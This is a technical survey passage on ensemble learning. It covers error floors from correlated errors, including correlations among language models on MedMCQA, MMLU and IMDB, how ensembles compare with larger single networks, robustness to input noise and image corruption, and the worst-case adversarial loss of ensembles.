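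Adding voters can lower the error rate on easy inputs and raise it on hard ones, so the overall error rate may be lowest at an intermediate ensemble size. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proves that any odd number of voters can be best when a vote uses a random subset of a fixed pool. For example, suppose that 2 of 101 classifiers are wrong on each easy input and 98 are wrong on each hard one. On easy inputs, five voters are always right because at most two can be wrong, while three voters occasionally fail. On hard inputs, five voters are right only in the rare case that they include all three correct classifiers, and seven are always wrong because they would need four. If easy inputs are common enough, five is the best number.

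### A closed form for the floor

To calculate the floor from accuracy and correlation, one has to assume how difficulty is distributed over the inputs. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, do this for language models that answer true-or-false questions. In their one-factor Gaussian model, each question has a value U that all models share, which we can read as how easy the question is. Model j also has its own independent noise ξⱼ. Both come from a standard normal distribution, and together they form a score

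Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1−ρ) ξⱼ.

The model answers wrongly if its score is below a threshold. The two square roots ensure that each score is standard normal and that any two scores have correlation ρ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A model with accuracy α is wrong with probability 1−α, so its threshold is Φ⁻¹(1−α). For an accuracy of 80%, the threshold is −0.84.

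Now let the number of models grow. For any one question U is fixed and the noises are independent, so the share of wrong answers settles at the probability that a single model errs on this question. The majority is wrong if that probability is above one half. Since the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, this happens exactly when √ρ U is below the threshold, or in other words when U is below Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ. The probability of drawing such a question is the error floor:

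Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ).

For models with 80% accuracy, the floor is 3% at ρ = 0.2, about 13% at ρ = 0.55 and about 19% at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 it is 20%, because every additional model is then a copy of the first.

Majority voting is already the best possible way to combine the answers if true and false statements are equally common and the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, so a cleverer rule would not lower this floor. Real models differ in accuracy, so a better rule or a better choice of models can still help.

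The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the hidden scores and differs from the ρ in the shared-variance formula. An observer sees only right and wrong answers, which are less strongly correlated than the scores. At 80% accuracy, a score correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33.

### Correlations among language models

Turkmen and colleagues estimated these score correlations on three data sets. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and IMDB contains film reviews to be labeled as positive or negative. They turned each exam question into two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and asked the models whether each was true. They tested 12 models on MedMCQA, 13 on MMLU and 12 on IMDB, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1.

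Models from the same family made more similar errors. On MedMCQA, error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On MMLU, they were about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between families. The table also includes error rates calculated with the closed form from each data set's mean accuracy and mean correlation, as a rough check of the formula. The other error rates come from tests by Turkmen and colleagues.

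| Data set | Mean accuracy | Mean ρ | Floor from the formula | Majority vote of all models | Best single model | Best selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.6% | 0.55 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 17.1% | 16.3% (5 models) |
| MMLU | 77.3% | 0.60 | 16.7% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 14.1% (6 models) |
| IMDB | 94.5% | 0.90 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% (6 models) |

The formula predicts the error of a vote among all models to within 0.7 percentage points, although the models differ in accuracy and in how correlated they are with one another. These votes were therefore already close to their floor, and adding more models of the same average quality would have changed little. The best single model did better than the full vote on every data set.

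The selected groups did better still. Turkmen and colleagues built them one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the truth. They combined the answers using a rule based on how often each pattern of answers occurred with "true" and with "false" in 80% of the data, and tested the rule on the remaining 20%. On MedMCQA, five models had an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for the best single model, GPT-5-chat, on the same test splits (16.9% on the full data). On IMDB, the improvement was smaller than the typical variation between test splits.

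Beyond five models, the MedMCQA error rose again, to 18.8% with all twelve. The floor doesn't explain this rise, because it only limits how far the error can fall. If the combination rule used the true frequencies, it could ignore any unhelpful model, so adding models would never increase the error. But the frequencies had to be estimated from only about 6,700 statements, and twelve true-or-false answers form 4,096 possible patterns, so many patterns had few examples or none.

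The error of a plain majority vote also rose, from 17.0% with the five most accurate models to 18.9% with all twelve. A majority vote has no frequencies to estimate, so limited data cannot be the whole explanation. Its error rose because the added models were less accurate, with the twelfth right 66% of the time.

When a question has more than two options, a minority of correct votes can still win if the wrong votes are spread over several answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found little spread, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

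In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 tested models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If the models had failed independently, the chance that all 37 would miss any question in common would have been below one in ten million, even if each had missed half of the questions. The 160 questions had ten options each. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

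Similar training explains only some of this agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

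That last finding suggests that better members may lower the floor by less than their accuracy implies. In the Gaussian model, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% at a correlation of 0.55 would lower the floor from 13% to 4%. If the correlation rose to 0.9 at the same time, the floor would fall only to 9%.

### Several networks or one larger one

Networks that differ only in their seeds can correct one another only where the seed affects the answer. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, measure this by dividing the members' disagreement by their average error rate. They call an ensemble's relative reduction in errors its improvement rate. For two classes and a competent ensemble, in the sense given earlier, they prove that

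r − 1 ≤ improvement rate ≤ r,

where r is the ratio of disagreement to error. Suppose the networks are wrong on 10% of the inputs. If two of them typically disagree on 4%, r is 0.4, so voting removes at most 40% of the errors. If they disagree on 15%, r is 1.5 and voting removes at least half. With two classes, r equals 2(1−L)(1−ρ), where L is the average error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors, so a low ratio is another sign of shared errors. At an error rate of 10%, r falls below 1 once ρ exceeds 0.44.

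Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of width and batch size. Whenever the ratio r was below 1, all five networks fit the training data perfectly, and such ensembles improved much less than the others. The team also tested 25 copies of the language model BERT, which had started from different seeds and were then trained further on seven smaller tasks. On all seven, r was below 1 and voting helped little.

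In experiments with a simpler type of classifier, the gain from voting was largest when the members were just big enough to fit their training data, and it shrank as they grew beyond that size. In random forests, the gain stayed the same past that point, because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its training sample, even when larger trees are allowed.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, in a simplified case, a single larger network does as well as an ensemble of large networks. Their networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. If there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of output weights fit the data exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely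 many such networks makes the same prediction at every input as a single network with infinitely many hidden units. The ensemble's error floor is therefore the error of that single network.

Something similar holds at practical sizes. An ensemble of M networks with D hidden units each has the same expected prediction as a single network with M × D hidden units. Averaging M networks divides the variance by M, and making one network M times wider reduces it by about the same factor. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks to predict California house prices, and ensembles had roughly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The equivalence fails when each member has fewer hidden units than there are training examples. Averaging then has an effect of its own, similar to penalising large weights.

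Language models trained on limited text behaved differently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) restricted training to 200 million tokens (pieces of text) and asked how low the cross-entropy loss on new text could go with unlimited computing power. A single network with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57. Larger networks did better, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. From this trend, they estimated that an arbitrarily large network would reach 3.43.

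Ensembles of the 300-million-parameter networks had a lower limit, estimated at 3.34, and three networks were enough to get below 3.43. The loss above the limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, as it does for squared error. After Kim, Kotha and colleagues retuned the training for large ensembles, the estimated limit was 3.27, and eight networks reached 3.32. Network size still mattered, because ensembles of networks half as large had a limit above 3.43. Letting both the size and the number of networks grow gave the lowest estimate, 3.17. All these limits are extrapolations, and those for ensembles rest on only a few ensemble sizes.

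Accuracy levelled off in the same way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text and measured average accuracy over three mathematics tests. It was 35.8% for one network, 38.8% for an ensemble of two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight.

These results probably differ from those of Dern and colleagues for two reasons. First, a language model can learn new features, but a network with a fixed hidden layer cannot. Kim, Kotha and colleagues point to a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which many examples have several features that would each be enough to classify them. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, while networks with different seeds learn different ones, so the ensemble can use them all. Second, the proof by Dern and colleagues covers training with little or no penalty on large weights, whereas the best single language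 models needed a penalty up to 30 times the usual strength.

The ensemble's advantage does not depend on its total size, because one small network can hold most of what the ensemble learned. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had the eight-network ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, which is better than their estimate for an arbitrarily large network trained on the original data alone.

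### Diversity at the expense of accuracy

Making members more diverse lowers their correlation but often lowers their accuracy too. The closed form shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. For models with 80% accuracy, reducing ρ from 0.55 to 0.40 lowers the floor from about 13% to 9%. If accuracy also drops to about 76%, the floor returns to about 13%, and a larger drop makes the more diverse ensemble worse than the original.

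Mixing model families can reduce correlation without this drawback if equally good models are available. At 80% accuracy, the closed form gives an error floor of about 17% for ρ = 0.75, which is typical within a family on MedMCQA, and about 10% for ρ = 0.45, which is typical between families.

Turkmen and colleagues compared their selection method with a standard one that gives more weight to avoiding overlap. Both started with GPT-5-chat, which was right 83.1% of the time. In one representative run, their method then added GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with accuracies between 73% and 82%. The standard method's next two choices were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, the two weakest of the twelve models, with accuracies of 66% and 67%. Averaged over all runs, a majority vote of five models chosen by the standard method had an error of 22.0%, compared with 17.0% for the five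 most accurate models, even though four of those came from the same company.

Weaker members sometimes make a better ensemble. Kim, Kotha and colleagues retuned their language models by doubling the number of passes over the training text and halving the penalty on large weights. This made each network overfit more and perform worse alone, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. They suggest that the overfitted networks learned more varied features.

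Bagging makes decision trees more diverse and their forests more accurate, but Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which it harmed ensembles of large neural networks. This is probably because different seeds already make the networks diverse, so leaving training examples out of each bootstrap sample can reduce accuracy more than the added diversity improves it.

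## Random noise on the input

So far the randomness has come from the members' seeds, bootstrap samples or dropout masks. With input noise, every member receives the same noisy image, so averaging cancels only the part of the response to the noise that differs between members. If sensor grain raises every network's score for "dog", it raises the average too.

When ten networks process the same noisy photograph, they all receive the same grain, so averaging their outputs can cancel only the differences in how they respond to it. Averaging ten photographs of the same scene from different cameras would remove most of the grain, because each camera would add its own.

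### A linear example

Linear classifiers show exactly how much cancels. Suppose there are two classes and each input x consists of 10,000 numbers. Member i has a list of 10,000 weights, wᵢ. Its margin is wᵢ·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights. The weights have two parts:

wᵢ = s + uᵢ.

All members share the vector s, which has length 1, and each member i also has its own vector uᵢ, which has length 3. The uᵢ are at right angles to s, to one another and to the input x, and s·x equals 1. Every member and their average therefore have a margin of 1 on the clean input.

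Averaging leaves the margin alone but shortens the weights. The averaged weights are s + (u₁ + … + u_K)/K. Squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so the squared length of this average is 1 + 9K/K², or 1 + 9/K. An attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving the input directly against the weights, and a step of length t then lowers it by t√(1+9/K). The distance to the decision boundary, where the margin reaches zero, is therefore

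1/√(1+9/K).

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 10,000 numbers changes the margin by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ√(1+9/K). The ensemble errs if the margin falls below zero, which has probability Φ(−distance/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When σ equals the distance, the error rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. The length of the noise is the square root of the sum of 10,000 squares that average σ², so it is typically about 100σ. Noise that causes a 16% error rate is therefore about 100 times as long as the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

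| K | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of noise causing 16% errors | Error rate at σ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 32 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 73 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 96 | 0.12% |
| Limit | 1 | 100 | 0.08% |

Noise tolerance and adversarial distance increase and level off together, because both depend on the length of the averaged weights, which cannot fall below the length of s. The shared-variance formula gives the same floor. The noise responses of two members have a correlation of 0.1, so averaging can reduce the variance to no less than a tenth of a single member's and increase the tolerable noise by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

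The distance levels off later than the variance does. Ten members remove 90% of the variance that averaging can remove but achieve only 60% of the possible gain in distance.

Error rates under noise can make the protection look much better than it is. At σ = 0.32, going from one member to the limit reduces errors about 200-fold but makes the perturbation an attacker needs only 3.2 times as long. The limit predictor withstands most noise of length 100 but fails against a chosen perturbation slightly longer than 1.

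### The √d gap

The factor of 100 is √d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor was √3,072, or about 55. The noise's total length grows as σ√d, but its component along the weights stays at about σ in any dimension.

For any linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the relation as

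distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

They give the example of a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is about 0.23 away from the original, however many values the input has. With three values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The ratio is below √3,072 because noise that causes 1% errors is weaker than noise that causes 16%.

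Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the gap in another way. They studied how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. For linear classifiers, this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the distance to the boundary. High-dimensional classifiers can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise even for images very close to the boundary.

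Fawzi and his co-authors also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. A perturbation that is mostly random but slightly adversarial can thus be almost as hard to see as a fully adversarial one.

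### Curved boundaries

The relation depends on a fairly flat decision boundary. Without one, noise tolerance can be much more or much less than √d times the adversarial distance. Suppose the only misclassified region near an image is a tiny ball. An attacker can reach it with a small step, but random noise almost never lands in it, so the ratio can be far more than √d. If misclassified points instead surround the image on all sides at the same distance, a step of that length in any direction reaches them, so noise tolerance equals the adversarial distance.

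Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between pairs of classes curve only slightly. The condition is strict, since for a single random direction in CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The theorem does not apply to boundaries that curve more sharply, though the relation may still hold for some of them.

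The formula held well for the four networks tested, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph collection ImageNet. The tests restricted perturbations to random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. On average, the shortest successful perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. These subspaces have several dimensions, so the results support the formula more directly for partly random noise than for a single random direction.

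Ford and colleagues compared each test image's tolerance of Gaussian noise with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most images, the two were close to the linear relation. When noise with a typical length of 31.4 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The linear relation put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Another attack found an image only 0.024 away that the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong class can therefore be a poor guide to how close another one is.

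If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much of a Gaussian distribution must lie close to a region of a given probability. The bound also applies to the limit predictor, so as long as noise causes that many errors in the limit, adding members cannot move them beyond this bound. However, the bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, and an attacker who starts at the clean image may have farther to go.

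A defence can also raise adversarial distance while lowering noise tolerance. Ford and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had trained on adversarial examples and withstood small changes to each pixel. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had probably learned to threshold its inputs, which makes its response far from linear.

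For ensembles, the linear account works best when the noise is mild. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, split each network's output into its value on the clean image and its response to the noise. The variance of each part follows the shared-variance formula with its own correlation, so the two variances can level off at different values as the ensemble grows. They checked this with 50 small networks on 100 images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each image. At σ = 0.25, the noise response averaged close to zero, as it does for a linear classifier. With stronger noise it often did not, which means the noise shifted the outputs in a consistent direction. Averaging the members does not remove a shift they share.

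### Corrupted images

Blur, fog and compression also tend to push networks in a consistent direction, so the linear example applies less to them. The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply many kinds of corruption to the standard test images, each at five levels of severity.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods on 16 kinds of image corruption. Accuracy fell for every method as the corruption became more severe, but the ensembles remained the most accurate. The researchers also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence.

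The table shows results over all 80 combinations of corruption and severity. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted class probabilities, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, ten networks | ImageNet, one network | ImageNet, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, lower quartile | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.553 | 0.503 |
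| Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Brier score, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.914 | 0.835 |
| Calibration error, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| Calibration error, median | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Calibration error, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.053 |

The improvement in calibration is large because single networks remain overconfident on corrupted images. If two networks each assign 95% probability to different answers, their average assigns at most 50% to either. Temperature scaling takes less compute than an ensemble and works for mild corruption. It adjusts a single network's confidence by a constant factor chosen on clean images, and it reduced the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 to 0.049. At the upper quartile, the error was still 0.180, well above the ensemble's 0.110.

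An ensemble may not be better calibrated than a single network, because calibration error, unlike the Brier score, is not a convex loss. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on online advertisements and simulated noise by randomly replacing some input categories. An ensemble of ten networks had a slightly lower median Brier score than one network (0.366 against 0.385), but a slightly higher median calibration error (0.100 against 0.097).

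On CIFAR-10, ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain. Later experiments have mostly stayed near that size. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) used four networks, partly because of the diminishing returns that Ovadia and colleagues reported, and closely reproduced their results at the highest severity. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) speeds up training by adding noise to the networks' weights. On CIFAR-10-C, its ensembles were more accurate than a single network at every severity and about as accurate as ordinary ensembles, though on clean images they were noticeably less well calibrated.

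Averaging also helps more on noisy images, because members disagree more when images are unfamiliar. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, point out that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' mean score by exactly the variance of their predictions. They found more variance on shifted images than on clean ones. But when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the variance was nearly the same for both. Averaging therefore helps more under corruption because more images leave each network unsure.

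### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues found that ensembles were about as robust as single networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images. For 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, they compared error on the original test set with error on new photographs of the same classes. The points lay close to a line, so accuracy on the original images largely predicted accuracy on the new ones. Ensembles of four networks fell on nearly the same line, and combining different architectures did not change this. Results on corrupted images led to the same conclusion.

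An ensemble makes fewer errors on corrupted images than its members do, but a single network that matches the ensemble on clean images should do about as well on corrupted ones. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had nearly identical Brier scores on both the original test set and a new one. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, and their gains on the original test set had a correlation of 0.81.

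Earlier experiments by Ovadia and colleagues seem to contradict this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to severe corruption. But the wider network had only about four times as many parameters as the original, far fewer than the ensemble of ten. More importantly, Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that matched them on clean images, and Ovadia and colleagues did not look for such a network.

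Increasing a network's size may not be enough to make it well calibrated on shifted images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration on these images tended to get worse as networks trained from scratch became larger. A network of the same design was better calibrated when it had first been trained on a large general image collection, so the improvement came from pretraining.

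In the simplified case that Dern and colleagues analysed, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide network also make the same prediction on every noisy copy of an image, so they have the same noise tolerance and adversarial distances.

Results for ordinary networks trained on noisy images are mixed. Horváth and colleagues compared ensembles of 20-layer networks with a single 110-layer network, which has about six times as many parameters as one 20-layer network. The table shows the percentage of 500 CIFAR-10 images for which the model chose the correct class for a majority of 100,000 noisy copies. Consistency training also penalises a network for treating noisy copies of the same image differently.

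| Training and noise level | One small network | Five small networks | Fifty small networks | One large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, σ = 0.25 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Noisy images, σ = 0.5 | 65.2% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Consistency training, σ = 0.25 | 71.8% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 75.6% |
| Consistency training, σ = 0.5 | 62.6% | 62.2% | 61.6% | 63.2% |

Five small networks did better than the large one with plain noise training but worse with consistency training, possibly because consistency training already removes much of the variation that averaging would cancel. The differences are small, since one percentage point is only five images. The measure also misses improvements on images where the correct class already had a majority, such as when an ensemble raises the share of correct answers on an image's noisy copies from 60% to 90%.

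In all these experiments, going from five members to fifty changed accuracy by less than one point. Training on noise can change accuracy much more because it changes the response that all members share, which corresponds to s in the linear example. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on noise raised a single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, the grain typical of low light, from 59.3% to 91.8%. But the same training lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 92.2% to 58.9%.

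## Worst-case perturbations and the limit predictor

Random noise is independent of the networks that classify the image, but an attacker can fit a perturbation to them. How closely it fits depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only the training procedure needs a perturbation that works on networks they have never seen, while one with access to the ensemble's members can also look for weaknesses specific to those networks.

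### Perturbations chosen in advance

Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker fixes a perturbation of one image before the defender draws any random seeds. If 40% of possible members classify the perturbed image correctly, Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger ensemble helps the attacker. The perturbation fools a single member 60% of the time but a majority of 101 members about 98% of the time. If 60% of possible members are correct instead, the attacker's success rate falls from 40% against one member to about 2% against 101.

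An attacker who has to commit to a perturbation in advance should therefore look for one that fools the limit predictor. Against a large enough ensemble, such a perturbation will almost always work, whatever the seeds, and any other will almost always fail.

This is Condorcet's theorem applied to the perturbed image, and it holds only if the attacker chose the perturbation without seeing the members. If the attacker picks a perturbation because most of these particular members fail on it, the members' errors are no longer independent.

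### The largest loss within the budget

For an attacker who knows the members, the relevant quantity is the largest loss within the perturbation budget. Let f be a prediction function, which gives an output for every input, and let

A(f) = max L(f(x+δ)),

where L is the loss and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget.

Mattei and Garreau prove their monotonicity theorem for any convex loss on a convex set of predictions, so a "prediction" can be a whole function, with an output for every point within the budget. The application to attackers is derived here from their theorem and the fact that A is a convex function of f.

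To see this, average two networks f and g, and let δ* be the worst perturbation for the average. Because L is convex, the average's loss at δ* is at most the mean of the two networks' losses at δ*. Neither of those can exceed that network's own maximum, so

A((f+g)/2) ≤ (A(f)+A(g))/2.

For exchangeable members, the theorem then gives

A(f̄_∞) ≤ E[A(f̄_K)] ≤ E[A(f̄_{K−1})],

where f̄_K is the average of K members and f̄_∞ is the limit predictor. Expected worst-case cross-entropy never rises as the ensemble grows, and it never falls below that of the limit predictor.

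In the following example, there are two classes, and an attacker can choose among three perturbations. The table shows the probability that each network assigns to the correct class.

| Perturbation | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The attacker would choose the first perturbation against network A alone and the second against network B alone, with a cross-entropy of 2.30 in either case. The worst perturbation against the average is the third, with a cross-entropy of only 1.20. Adding more networks like A and B in equal numbers would not reduce this further, because they all respond to the third perturbation in the same way. The gain per member that strongly convex losses guarantee at a fixed input is therefore not guaranteed in the worst case.

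The average still gives the wrong answer under all three perturbations. The inequality holds for convex losses but not for accuracy, so an ensemble's robust accuracy can fall on some inputs while its worst-case loss improves.

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves a special case of this convexity for linear predictors. A linear predictor's worst-case error is its ordinary error plus the budget times a norm of the weights. Both terms are convex in the weights, and so is the square of their sum.

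*Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) splits the expected worst-case cross-entropy into a bias and a variance over repeated training runs. In this decomposition, each trained model has its own worst perturbation. An attacker must use the same perturbation on every member of an ensemble, which is why averaging can lower the worst-case loss.

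### Do the members' gradients cancel?

The inequality concerns the true maximum, which a real attack may not find. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked up to 30 image classifiers at once by following their averaged gradient. As they added models, the gradients conflicted more, and their average shrank until a standard attack stopped making progress. Attacks designed to reduce this conflict did not stall. A large ensemble can therefore look robust only because the attack has stalled.

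Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, see such cancellation as real protection. For very small perturbations, the largest possible change in the loss is proportional to the length of the gradient. If the gradients of N members average to zero and have pairwise correlation ρ, their theorem makes an ensemble's vulnerability proportional to

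σ × √((1+(N−1)ρ)/N),

which is σ times the square root of the shared-variance formula. With uncorrelated gradients, vulnerability would fall as 1/√N and approach zero.

The assumption that the gradients average to zero is doubtful. Wu and colleagues justify it by saying that a well-trained model has converged. But convergence makes the gradient with respect to the weights small, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, which can stay large. Any part of the input gradient that all members share remains after averaging, so vulnerability levels off above zero as the ensemble grows.

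### Every perturbation at once

The law of large numbers shows that the ensemble approaches its limit at any single point, but robust accuracy depends on every point within the perturbation budget. The ensemble and its limit could still differ widely at some other point, however many members the ensemble has.

This cannot happen if we also assume that all members are Lipschitz with the same constant M, meaning that moving the input by a distance t changes each output by at most Mt. The proof is a standard covering argument. We can choose finitely many points so that every point within the budget is close to one of them. With enough members, the ensemble is close to its limit at all the chosen points. Neither the ensemble nor its limit can change much between a chosen point and the points near it, so the two are close everywhere within the budget.

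If the limit predictor's margin is at least m > 0 at every point within the perturbation budget, the ensemble classifies all of those points correctly once its class scores there are within m/2 of the limit predictor's. If the limit predictor is wrong at some point within the budget, a large enough ensemble is wrong there too. The ensemble's robust accuracy therefore approaches the limit predictor's as the ensemble grows, except on inputs whose smallest margin within the budget is zero.

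A trained network with the usual kinds of layers is Lipschitz over a bounded set of images, though its constant may be very large. Its vote is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary. The argument therefore covers ensembles that average scores but not ensembles that take a majority vote.

Convergence over the whole budget may also take many more members. Suppose the limit predictor gives the correct one of two classes a probability of at least 0.6 throughout an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. For a perturbation fixed in advance, a standard bound shows that about 230 members are enough for a correct answer with 99% probability. The covering argument requires about 875,000 to guarantee this for all perturbations at once, even with M = 1. Ensembles of real networks may need far fewer, since the covering argument allows for the worst possible behaviour in all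 3,072 dimensions. But an ensemble whose accuracy on clean images has settled could still be far from its limit under attack.

Adding members thus removes weaknesses that come from a particular seed, but not those that the training procedure produces repeatedly. Even if every network has adversarial examples of its own, the limit predictor can still be robust if each example fools few other networks, in which case a large ensemble will be robust too. If the limit predictor is not robust, adding members of the same kind cannot fix it.

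*Strength in Numbers* found that ordinary ensembles failed against stronger attackers, but that training an ensemble as a single model on adversarial examples made it more robust. That would be expected if ordinary training leaves many weaknesses that the members share and adversarial training removes some of them.

### How much do networks share?

Transfer experiments test this directly. An attacker makes adversarial examples for one network, the surrogate, and tries them on a target network that was not used to make them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, with four network designs and 500 images that all the compared networks had classified correctly. The table shows how often a plain gradient attack caused an error, with budgets in the ℓ∞ norm.

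| Surrogate | Target | Budget | Success on surrogate | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three ordinary networks of other designs | 4/255 | 100% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three ordinary networks of other designs | 16/255 | 100% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 32.2% | 5.6% |
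| Adversarially trained networks | Adversarially trained networks of other designs | 4/255 | 14.2% to 42.0% | 5.8% |

Adversarial inputs seem to transfer poorly between ordinary networks of different designs when the attacker has only one surrogate. The best specialised transfer attack did better, with an average success rate of 14.3% at 4/255 and 71.9% at 16/255. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, its success rate at 16/255 was only 11.7%.

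Wang and colleagues warn that a budget of 16/255 can exaggerate transfer, because a perturbation that large may simply damage the image. A plain attack on an adversarially trained Swin-B network fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time at this budget. At 4/255, the highest success rate of any such attack in the table was 5.8%.

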